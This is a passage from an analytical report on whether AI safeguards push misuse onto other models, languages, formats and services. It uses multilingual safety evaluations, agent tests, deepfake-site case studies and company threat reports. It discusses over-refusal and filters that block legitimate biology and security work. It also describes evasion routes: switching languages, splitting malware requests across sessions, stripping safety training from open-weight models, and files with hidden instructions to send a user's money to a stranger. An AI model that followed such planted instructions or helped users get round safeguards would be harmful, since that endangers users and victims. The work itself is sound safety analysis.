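The share b depends on the users as well as the filter. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk from the number of attempts, the damage each success would do, and the chance of success after a given amount of time. Safeguards make attempts take longer, so they stop people who are unwilling to spend that long. If getting round a filter adds 40 hours and four in five people would give up before then, b is 0.8. If someone publishes a method that takes an hour, b falls even though the filter has not changed.

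### How learning reduces the gain

The values of b, d and q change as people learn. This invented example again has 1,000 attempts, and h and g both equal 1.

| Stage | b | d | q | Gross harm averted | Net harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few blocked users can make the alternative work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 800 | 720 |
| Users share advice about it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 800 | 560 |
| The alternative itself improves | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 800 | 440 |
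| Users also find a way round the original safeguard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 500 | 275 |

The net benefit falls by almost 40% between the first stage and the third. The company would not see this in its own figures, because the safeguard still stops 800 attempts.

Open-weight models are improving in this way. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In less than a year, open-weight models may therefore be able to do hacking tasks that only closed models can do today.

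Even a temporary obstacle has value. AISI describes the delay before attackers can get the same capabilities without safeguards as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders use that time to repair vulnerable software, later attacks will do less harm. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats all attempts as happening at once.

A capable model also doesn't guarantee success. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) draws on prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from threat actors' computers. Safeguards had given little protection, but what people achieved depended largely on their skill. Novices produced malicious tools that worked to some extent, but they could barely improve them. The logs probably under-represent people who gave up at the first refusal, since they would have left few prompts to collect. So q may stay well below 1 for novices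 even when a good alternative is available.

### When one success is enough

Some actors will keep trying until something works. Suppose one of them has five independent routes to the same result, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If a company completely closes the route through its own service, the actor's chance falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 per cent. That is a reduction of only about a sixth, even though the company has removed all the risk on its own service.

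The company's choice of which route to close matters more when some routes are easier than others. If one route has a 50 per cent chance of working and the other four have 10 per cent each, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. Closing the easy route lowers that to 34 per cent, while closing one of the others lowers it only to 64 per cent.

For most fraud, the total number of frauds matters more than this calculation. Each fraud has its own victim, so preventing 560 out of 1,000 is a large benefit even if the rest succeed. The chance of at least one success matters more when a single success would be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon. Suppose ten persistent actors each have the original five routes. Closing one route for all of them reduces the expected number who succeed from 4.1 to 3.4, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent.

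Real routes are rarely independent. The same trick may work on several models, and a person who lacks a skill needed for one route will usually still lack it when trying the next. A failed attempt may teach an actor something useful or lead to an arrest that prevents further attempts.

Suppose that only one actor in five has the skill to use any of the five routes, and that a skilled actor succeeds on each route half the time. The average chance of success on each route is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 19 per cent, instead of 41. Closing one route lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, because a skilled actor will probably succeed on one of the other four. In this case, assuming independence overstates both the danger and the value of closing a single route.

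A barrier at a step every route shares would do much more. For example, if making an essential material harder to buy halved the number of actors able to complete that step, the overall chance of success would also halve.

### Where to put the next safeguard

The first implication is that close substitutes need protecting together. In the example where a safeguard averts 560 units of harm, a perfect filter on the original channel would raise the figure to 700. Keeping the existing filter and reducing q from 0.6 to 0.2 in the alternative channels would raise it to 720. Once the first channel has a reasonably good safeguard, it may therefore be better to improve protection in the alternatives next. *Nature plays with dice* makes a similar recommendation for defending against an adversary.

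No company can do this alone. OpenAI reports that threat actors increasingly appear to use several models, so many may already have an alternative when one model blocks them. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which every leading developer would adopt defences that some already use. Anthropic says it shared its findings with other companies when it saw weapons developers working across platforms. Neither approach can fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, which is a reason to assess its risks before release.

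Close substitutes also exist within one service. An Iranian user building malware had little success with openly malicious requests to Claude but did better after splitting the work into small tasks across separate sessions. A safeguard that examines an account's activity as a whole could cover both routes, while examining each session by itself leaves the second one open.

Several layers of safeguards can protect the same channel, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that if one fails, the others may still work. The benefit again depends on whether the layers fail independently. Two filters that each miss 20 per cent of harmful requests will together miss only 4 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same requests.

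Some displacement is acceptable. If blocked users in the example turn to something a quarter as harmful, the net harm averted is 740 out of a possible 800. If they turn to something equally harmful but succeed only one time in ten, the net harm averted is 760. A company that can't stop people from moving can still try to leave them with only slow, difficult or less damaging options. That is a better aim than eliminating displacement, which might require restricting so many channels that legitimate users would suffer.

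Other measures reduce harm whichever route people take. Clymer and colleagues mention making society more resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix vulnerable software. In the example, 200 attempts get past the safeguard and another 240 succeed elsewhere, leaving 440 units of harm. If better defences halved the damage from each success, 220 units would remain, and misusers could not avoid those defences by switching models.

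## Do safeguards carry over to neighbouring languages, formats and tools?

A safeguard prevents more harm if it also works on the routes that blocked users try next. Road engineers sometimes get this benefit without extra work. For example, closing London side streets to through traffic made some junctions on the surrounding main roads safer. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English may likewise make it refuse them in Arabic, but if it doesn't, blocked users can easily switch to Arabic.

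### How refusal training works

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Refusal training adjusts the model's parameters to make refusals and safe answers to harmful requests more likely. In a common variant, the developer supplies a safe and an unsafe answer to each request, and the training makes the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one.

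No developer can list every harmful request, so safety training has to work on requests that weren't among its examples. How well it does depends partly on which examples were used. *MPO* (2025) translated 100 safety questions into several languages and calculated how strongly three small models favoured the safe answer over the unsafe one. The preference was stronger in some languages than in others, and to some extent it tracked how safely the model behaved in each.

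Some languages have few safety training examples. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined datasets presented as multilingual and found no native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content in two groups of African languages. Some gaps look easy to fix, though. In one dataset, the Hausa translations fell below the creators' quality standard, while Swahili translations from the same process passed comfortably. The largest AI companies mostly keep their training examples private, and those may cover more.

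How far safety training carries over also depends on what the model already represents as harmful. A model converts each request into a long list of numbers, and a pattern in those numbers, called the refusal direction, governs whether it refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found nearly the same pattern across the languages it studied, but outside English, the models often separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly. A model can therefore have a working refusal mechanism in a language and still answer a harmful request, because the request doesn't trigger the mechanism.

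Safety training in English seems to help another language more when the model processes the two languages in similar ways. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that models were safer to begin with in languages that shared more safety-related pathways with well-resourced languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in languages with little training text connected only weakly to the model's English representation of harm. That evidence is correlational, but both results fit the same pattern.

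Finally, a safeguard's coverage depends on whether it checks requests, answers or actions. A filter on requests can miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, and a filter on answers can miss the actions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools such as a payment tool. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's response and actions both stay within the company's policies, instead of only counting refusals.

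A refusal can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then gave specific details on how to inject more safely. A count of refusals might record that as a success, but Anthropic's graders marked many such responses as failures, even when the model discouraged drug use.

### Languages

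Researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4's safeguards often failed in languages with little training data, a finding that *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) cites as background to its work on Somali. The gap between widely spoken languages is small on the leading models of 2026. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model handled 97.84 per cent of harmful requests safely, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

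Mixing languages within a prompt doesn't necessarily weaken a model's safeguards either. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested prompts whose parts were in different languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4 and 99.5 per cent of harmful requests in all nine arrangements. A Mistral model's refusal rate depended more on which part was in which language.

The most careful comparison of languages is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Africa, Europe, North America and Australia. The testers put up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages to two older open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Native speakers checked the translations, and human reviewers judged the responses.

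The reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The average difference between the two models was about as large as the gap between English and the lowest-scoring languages. In Kiswahili, the models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. A user blocked in English might have gained as much by switching models as by switching languages.

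Some of the apparent differences between languages are probably noise, since most results come from a single run. The Canadian team found that the models were as likely to give an acceptable answer in English and an unacceptable one in Cantonese as the reverse.

The way researchers grade answers can also create or hide a gap. Vij and colleagues had a third model grade the same responses, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of them in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. In the most common disagreement, the model accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Counting refusals can also mislead, because the models' answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt no. A lower refusal rate in those languages could partly reflect politeness.

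*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models. In a test covering 18 languages, GPT-5.2 scored 77.5 per cent for safety, Gemini 3 Pro 67 per cent, Qwen3-VL 64 per cent and Doubao 1.8 about 52 per cent. The same models scored between 80 and 92 per cent on text benchmarks that were mostly in English. But the two tests used different prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to language alone.

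Less-resourced languages are still a concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, warns that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in these languages and in prompts that mix languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing gap in how much safety researchers study different languages. The survey didn't measure how models behave, but it helps explain why good figures are scarce. All seven languages in Anthropic's tests have tens of millions of speakers, so the results are little evidence of how models behave in Somali or Hausa.

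### Text, images and speech

Ma and colleagues also tested whether models respond safely when a request includes an image. The table shows the average share of safe responses on standard benchmarks.

| Model | Text only | Text with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% |

Three of the four models did slightly better with images and one did worse. The benchmarks differ between the columns, so gaps of a few points mean little. The difference between models is much clearer. GPT-5.2 was about 25 points ahead of Grok in both formats. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of harmful requests that combined text and images. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

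Safeguards look weaker when the model produces the image. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark for image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro responded safely 60 per cent of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 about 48 per cent. These models are separate from the companies' chatbots and have their own safeguards, so there is no reason to expect a chatbot's refusal training to protect the same company's image generator.

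None of these tests covers speech. If software turns speech into text before the model reads it, the safeguards for text should mostly apply, except where the transcription is wrong. A model that takes in sound directly would need its own test.

### Conversations and agents

Models are usually safer in a single exchange than over a long conversation. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the extra filters it adds in its products. The model responded safely to 99.3 per cent of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent of longer conversations on the subject (with a margin of error of 14 points). For child safety, the figures were 99.9 and 84 per cent.

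Part of that drop arises because a conversation counts as a failure if the model makes a mistake in any reply. A model that gets each reply right 95 per cent of the time would get through ten replies without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

The same model can be safer on one of its developer's services than on another. On its claude.ai website, Anthropic gives the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which include safety rules. Developers who connect to the model directly get no system prompt unless they write one. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47 per cent of harmful requests with Anthropic's system prompt and 5.33 per cent without it, about 11 times as many. Anthropic's other safeguards reduce the risk on both routes, but anyone with a developer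 account can easily switch from the website to direct access.

Anthropic also tested its models as agents, giving them 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware, and 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, such as collecting people's data without permission. The table compares the share of these requests and tasks that each model refused with the share of ordinary harmful requests it handled safely. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards around it, and Anthropic ran all these tests without those safeguards.

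| Model | Single requests handled safely | Malicious coding refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 85.7% |

All four models did worse as agents than in single exchanges, but their weak points differed. Opus 5 refused the fewest coding requests but the most computer tasks. Someone blocked by one Claude model could therefore sometimes succeed with another.

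Newer models don't always close these gaps. Anthropic (2026) reports in its *Transparency Hub* that Opus 5.5, released in September, refused 79.5 per cent of the computer tasks, down from 93.8 per cent for Opus 5. The fall is probably not due to a harder test, because the score for Mythos 5.1 rose slightly between the two reports.

The government institutes also tested agents, which scored much lower. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or obtain private information. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. A larger closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks, and a smaller open-weight model passed about 23 per cent.

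These scores are far below the 85.1 and 73.7 per cent from the institutes' conversational test, but much of the difference may be unrelated to safety. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or, in some cases, by failing to use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The two exercises also used different models and covered different subjects. Seah and colleagues suggest only that the results may point to greater safety problems in agents. Anthropic's figures support that idea more directly.

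Language made no consistent difference to the agents' performance. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40 per cent, but only because of the larger model's results. With 156 tasks per language, three tasks are enough to change a score by about two percentage points.

### Kinds of harm

In recent Claude models, safeguards vary more by subject than by language. Mythos Preview showed minimal differences between seven languages but failed on more than a quarter of harmful requests about illegal and controlled substances. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed on fewer than 5 per cent of those requests. This subject also accounts for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Fable 5.1's failure rate on single requests was 0.1 per cent for child safety, 0.3 per cent for elections and 4.3 per cent for disordered eating.

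In the joint test of ten languages, protection was generally strongest against violations of intellectual property and weakest against prompts designed to override the model's instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of these override prompts acceptably. English was not always the safest language, scoring about 8 per cent below the best other language on privacy for one model and 14 per cent below for the other. If people switch languages to get round a safeguard, some could therefore gain by switching to English.

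An average can also hide a weakness in one area. In Ma and colleagues' text tests, Qwen3-VL averaged 80 per cent across five benchmarks, compared with 92 for GPT-5.2. Qwen3-VL scored only 45 per cent on the benchmark that measures whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. Without that benchmark, the two models would average 89 and 90 per cent. Qwen3-VL therefore refuses explicitly harmful requests about as reliably as GPT-5.2, and its lower average comes almost entirely from its bias score.

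Even the 45 per cent figure may be too harsh. Ma and colleagues first used another Qwen model to remove the easy questions. If "easy" meant questions that this model answered correctly, the remaining questions would be unusually hard for a related model such as Qwen3-VL.

Average scores are least likely to reveal a gap that affects only one subject in one language. Anthropic's single-request test covers 16 subjects in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If each combination had the same number of prompts and a model failed half the requests in one of them, its overall score would fall by less than half a percentage point. Onuoha and colleagues found that examples on self-harm and sexual content in African languages were missing, which could lead to this kind of gap. Outsiders could see it only if the developer published results for each combination.

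### Before and after training

All these figures measure how well safeguards cover different channels at one moment. To find out whether training in one channel changes how well safeguards work in another, researchers need to test a model in the second channel before and after training it in the first.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) comes close to doing this. Its method makes a small permanent change to a model's parameters that strengthens the internal pattern associated with refusal. The researchers extracted that pattern from prompts in either English or Arabic, used it to alter several models, and tested them in both languages. The models generally refused more of the harmful requests even in the language that wasn't used to extract the pattern, which is a diffusion of benefits.

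The method adjusts a model directly instead of training it on examples, so ordinary refusal training might carry over to a second language less well, or better. The result also may not hold for languages with less text to learn from than English and Arabic. The comparison between languages covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse more harmless requests in the second language.

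Other researchers have extended protection on purpose. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) took 802 harmful English requests with safe responses, translated them into languages including Chinese, Bengali and Thai, and used the pairs to train the parts of the model that those languages share with English. *Who Bridges Safety?* trained shared pathways in a similar way. On the two models tested, fewer attacks succeeded on average with its method than with the alternatives compared. These studies show that protection is fairly easy to extend, but they don't show that it spreads without help, because a language that receives translated examples has been treated.

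We can also make a cruder comparison between successive versions of a model. From Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, the refusal rate rose from 66.6 to 84.3 per cent for malicious coding requests and from 58.9 to 82.6 per cent for harmful computer tasks. The rate rose more for computer tasks, where it had been lower, which is the opposite of what we would expect if improving protection in one setting weakened it in the other. But Anthropic changed much else between the two versions and may have trained Haiku 5.5 for both settings.

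None of these experiments found that training a model to refuse in one language or setting made it less safe in another. The main evidence of such harm is still Fukui's simulations, which did not involve training. The limited evidence suggests that protection usually spreads to closely related channels, but weakly, if at all, to languages the model handles poorly. There are few true before-and-after tests, and nearly all compare languages rather than formats or tools.

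Even when a safeguard's benefit spreads to other channels, the gap between channels can widen. Suppose that training reduces the share of harmful requests a model answers from 30 to 5 per cent in English and, without any Somali examples, from 40 to 20 per cent in Somali. Before the training, a misuser who switched from English to Somali raised his chance of success by a third. After the training, switching quadruples his chance, so he has a stronger reason to switch. But he is still worse off than before, because his 20 per cent chance in Somali is lower than the 30 per cent he used to have in English.

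### When harmless requests are refused

Refusals can also spread to requests that a model should answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the boundary of what models treat as harmful. In every language tested, every model refused a higher share of these prompts than of the larger collection they came from. If languages share a refusal mechanism, a misplaced boundary in English could carry over to the others. The study didn't test this directly, because it didn't include training a model in one language and measuring excessive refusal in another.

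Recent models rarely refuse harmless requests on standard tests. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless but sensitive requests without a system prompt, and 0.34 per cent with the claude.ai system prompt. These requests covered the same 16 subjects and seven languages as the harmful ones. Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious security tasks than Haiku 4.5 but also helped with more of the permitted ones (98.9 per cent, up from 88.7 per cent), so better protection doesn't have to mean more unnecessary refusals.

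When there is a trade-off, whether it is worthwhile depends on how many of the requests are harmful. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, adding the system prompt would, at the rates for Fable 5.1, prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 31 refusals of legitimate requests. If only 100 were harmful, it would prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause about 34 such refusals. Adding the prompt is much less clearly worthwhile in the second case, though it may still be if the harm is serious enough.

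Separate filters can block far more requests than the model itself refuses. Anthropic added biology and cybersecurity filters to the earlier Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that nearly every question on these subjects was refused in tests by the company Vals AI. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, about 35 per cent were refused. The filters labelled science questions as biology or cybersecurity, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through.

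According to early company data cited in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 per cent of sessions with Fable 5 never switched to the older model. The filters mainly inconvenienced people working in or near the filtered subjects. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 block fewer legitimate requests by mistake than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but will still block some.

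Anthropic measured its refusal rates of 0 and 0.34 per cent on the model without these filters. A biologist could therefore meet frequent refusals from a model that scores almost perfectly on those tests, and may then turn to an open-weight model, as the Hugging Face staff did when their security work was blocked.

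## Has AI misuse been seen to move from one service to another?

To show displacement between AI services, a case needs a restriction with a known date, a fall in misuse where the restriction applied, a rise somewhere else, and a reason to connect the rise to the fall. Few published cases have all of these. The best evidence concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent, because websites announce their restrictions and outsiders can count what then appears on other sites.

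### Civitai's deleted models

The clearest case is Civitai's ban on models of real people. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face. Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter traced the deleted models to Hugging Face. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, of the University of Zurich, had a list of the models with a digital fingerprint of each file, which the reporter used to find copies. The people who copied the models had organised on Discord, a chat service, and had started when Civitai first signalled a change of policy. There is little doubt that the ban caused the move.

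It is less clear how much of the harm moved. The copies on Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The true share could be higher, because people were still uploading models at the time and may have put others elsewhere. But the uploaders gave the copies uninformative names, so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. That could stop a newcomer, though it hardly hinders a collector who belongs to the group. The figures also count models, not the images people made with them, so they don't measure how far the harm fell.

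Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed their models. This was considerate to people who had broken no rule when they uploaded, but it also gave the archivists time to copy the files. Hugging Face could probably have used the Zurich list to recognise unaltered copies, which would have been an easy way to protect its own service. The models were still on Hugging Face more than a week after 404 Media's article, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

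### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, which became one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes research that found 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on the site in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. The site closed on 5 May 2025, when a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

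Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether activity then rose on 4chan and two other forums, which they call A and B. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the House vote and the closure, they compared each section where people shared or requested deepfakes with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same forum. They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the deepfake section before the vote, and attributed any later gap to the vote and the closure.

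To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if that section had been the target. The last column of the table gives the share of sections with a result at least as extreme.

| Forum and section | Extra posts per week | Share at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.04 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.02 |
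| Site B, fakes | +17 | 0.54 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 0.17 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.10 |

The 4chan result was the most extreme of ten, so 0.10 was the lowest figure it could have had.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms rather than suppressing it. Their figures show that deepfake activity on these forums did not collapse, but are weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes.

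Site A should be the best place to look for those people, because it limits its deepfake section to well-known people and 95 per cent of the people in MrDeepfakes videos were celebrity women. But the rise on site A began in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the new law or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March. Either is possible, but in both cases users would have been responding to something other than the closure.

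The rise on site A also looks too large to be explained by MrDeepfakes posters moving there. The section gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or some 2,560 over the 23 weeks after the vote. According to an earlier count, only 1,880 people had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes. But some of MrDeepfakes' viewers, who far outnumbered its posters, may have started posting, and the 2,560 may include people who stopped for two months and came back.

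In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes, but most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends and colleagues. MrDeepfakes had mainly served a different demand. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so its traffic around the House vote is hard to interpret.

A more general explanation is that AI image tools kept improving and attracting users during 2025. That would raise the number of AI-generated images everywhere without affecting the ordinary pornography in the synthetic control, so a gap would open between the two even if nobody had moved. On site B, posts rose significantly only in the AI-generated section, which fits this explanation. Road engineers have the same problem with exposure when traffic grows.

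The study measures posts and contributors, not views. If the closure made deepfakes harder for casual viewers to find, harm to victims could have fallen even while posting increased elsewhere.

Researchers could also test for displacement after the limits xAI placed on Grok's image tools in early 2026. If blocked users went elsewhere, requests on forums such as 4chan should have risen in the following weeks.

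### What AI companies have seen

AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned can identify an individual or group more reliably than forum counts, although each company sees mainly its own service. The case that looks most like a change of provider involves an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 and named "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor.

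OpenAI called this a striking illustration of how such actors "can hop between models". Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) instead suggests that the overlap means the actor was using both tools. The published evidence can't show whether the actor moved to Claude because of the ban or had been using it all along, since the order of the two reports shows only when each company noticed.

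Another group, probably Russian, returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted its influence operation, "Stop News". This time the group was writing prompts that seemed to be for a different company's video model. That model did a separate job, so it supplemented ChatGPT rather than replacing it.

Several cases involve more than one service but don't show misuse moving between them. The operators of a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails and to research how DeepSeek, a Chinese model, could automate more of the work. OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead. They were interested in DeepSeek before OpenAI banned them, so the ban can't have caused that interest. The consultant whom Anthropic banned over the surveillance platform in Mali had also built it to run on a local model before the ban, and nobody reported that he replaced Claude with another model.

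Limits on where people can use a service don't always send them to another one either, because some people get round the limits. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, yet it found Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled that of North Korean hackers, though it could not confirm who was behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another group, probably in China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's records of these users can't show how many others gave up or chose a local model.

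In the most informative case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, with five of the original plan's six themes. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online from late October, but they did not appear to come from its models.

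The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign, but it is unclear whether another model took over the planning. The user described a wider programme with hundreds of staff who also ran the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. One of those models could have written the plan, or people could have.

The campaign achieved little in any case. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The operators had to publish their posts somewhere, so this safeguard applied whichever AI model they used.

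The table sets the main cases against the four requirements.

| Case | Dated restriction | Fall where it applied | Rise elsewhere | Reason to connect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai's ban | Yes | At least 50,000 models deleted | Over 5,000 copies on Hugging Face | Strong: the same files |
| MrDeepfakes | Yes | The site closed | More posts on some forums | Weak: timing and size fit poorly |
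| A2Z | Yes | OpenAI disrupted the operation | Same actor found on Claude | Unclear which service came first |
| Anti-Takaichi campaign | Yes | One request refused | The campaign went ahead | Strong, but no sign of which model helped, if any |
| Stop News | Yes | Not lasting: the group came back | A video model in addition | None |
| Emails and DeepSeek | Yes | OpenAI banned the accounts | Unconfirmed | None: the interest came before the ban |

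Only the Civitai case has all four, and it involved image models moving between websites. None of the chatbot cases shows that a ban or refusal increased misuse on another company's model. The companies' reports would usually miss such an increase, so the lack of examples is not good evidence that it is rare. People can also divide harmful work among several models, so that each provider sees only part of it.

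In some cases there may have been little to displace. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it banned in 2025 any ability beyond what public sources offered. Most of them wanted to do familiar work faster. If that is right, the bans mainly made their work less convenient, and a hacker who moved to another model would have regained only that convenience.

### A substitute that nobody can withdraw

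A company can close a website or ban an account, but a developer can never withdraw a model after releasing its weights, as AISI points out. Civitai had the same problem on a smaller scale, because deleting its models did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still use export controls, but only at certain chokepoints.

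How much a blocked user loses by switching depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI capability and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

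The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An average is therefore more useful for planning than the figure for any one date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's estimate of four to seven months came from different tests and an earlier model, GLM-5.2, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened.

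When closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

The result also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests, which would make the lag look shorter on those tests than it really is.

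None of this matters much to a fraudster who wants a convincing letter, because older open-weight models already write well enough, but it matters more to someone who needs the best available hacking ability. An open-weight model can also attract people who have never tried a closed one. Their misuse is not displacement, even if it looks the same in the statistics.

### Does this make safeguards on closed models futile?

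The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting closed models hinders defenders more than attackers. He writes that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a service that watches and blocks them when they can strip the safety training out of open-weight models that are only a few months behind. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they should gain more from wide access to the best models.

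Saxe supports some safeguards. He wants companies to offer strong hacking abilities widely while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He objects to keeping those abilities from most users, including defenders such as Hugging Face's security staff.

His claim that attackers avoid closed models is harder to accept. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, though that figure covers only those it caught and can't show what share of attackers stay away. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi described having access to DeepSeek and Qwen, but still returned to ChatGPT two weeks after it had refused to help. Some people evidently find closed models useful enough to risk a ban, and the safeguards on those models can at least act on these people.

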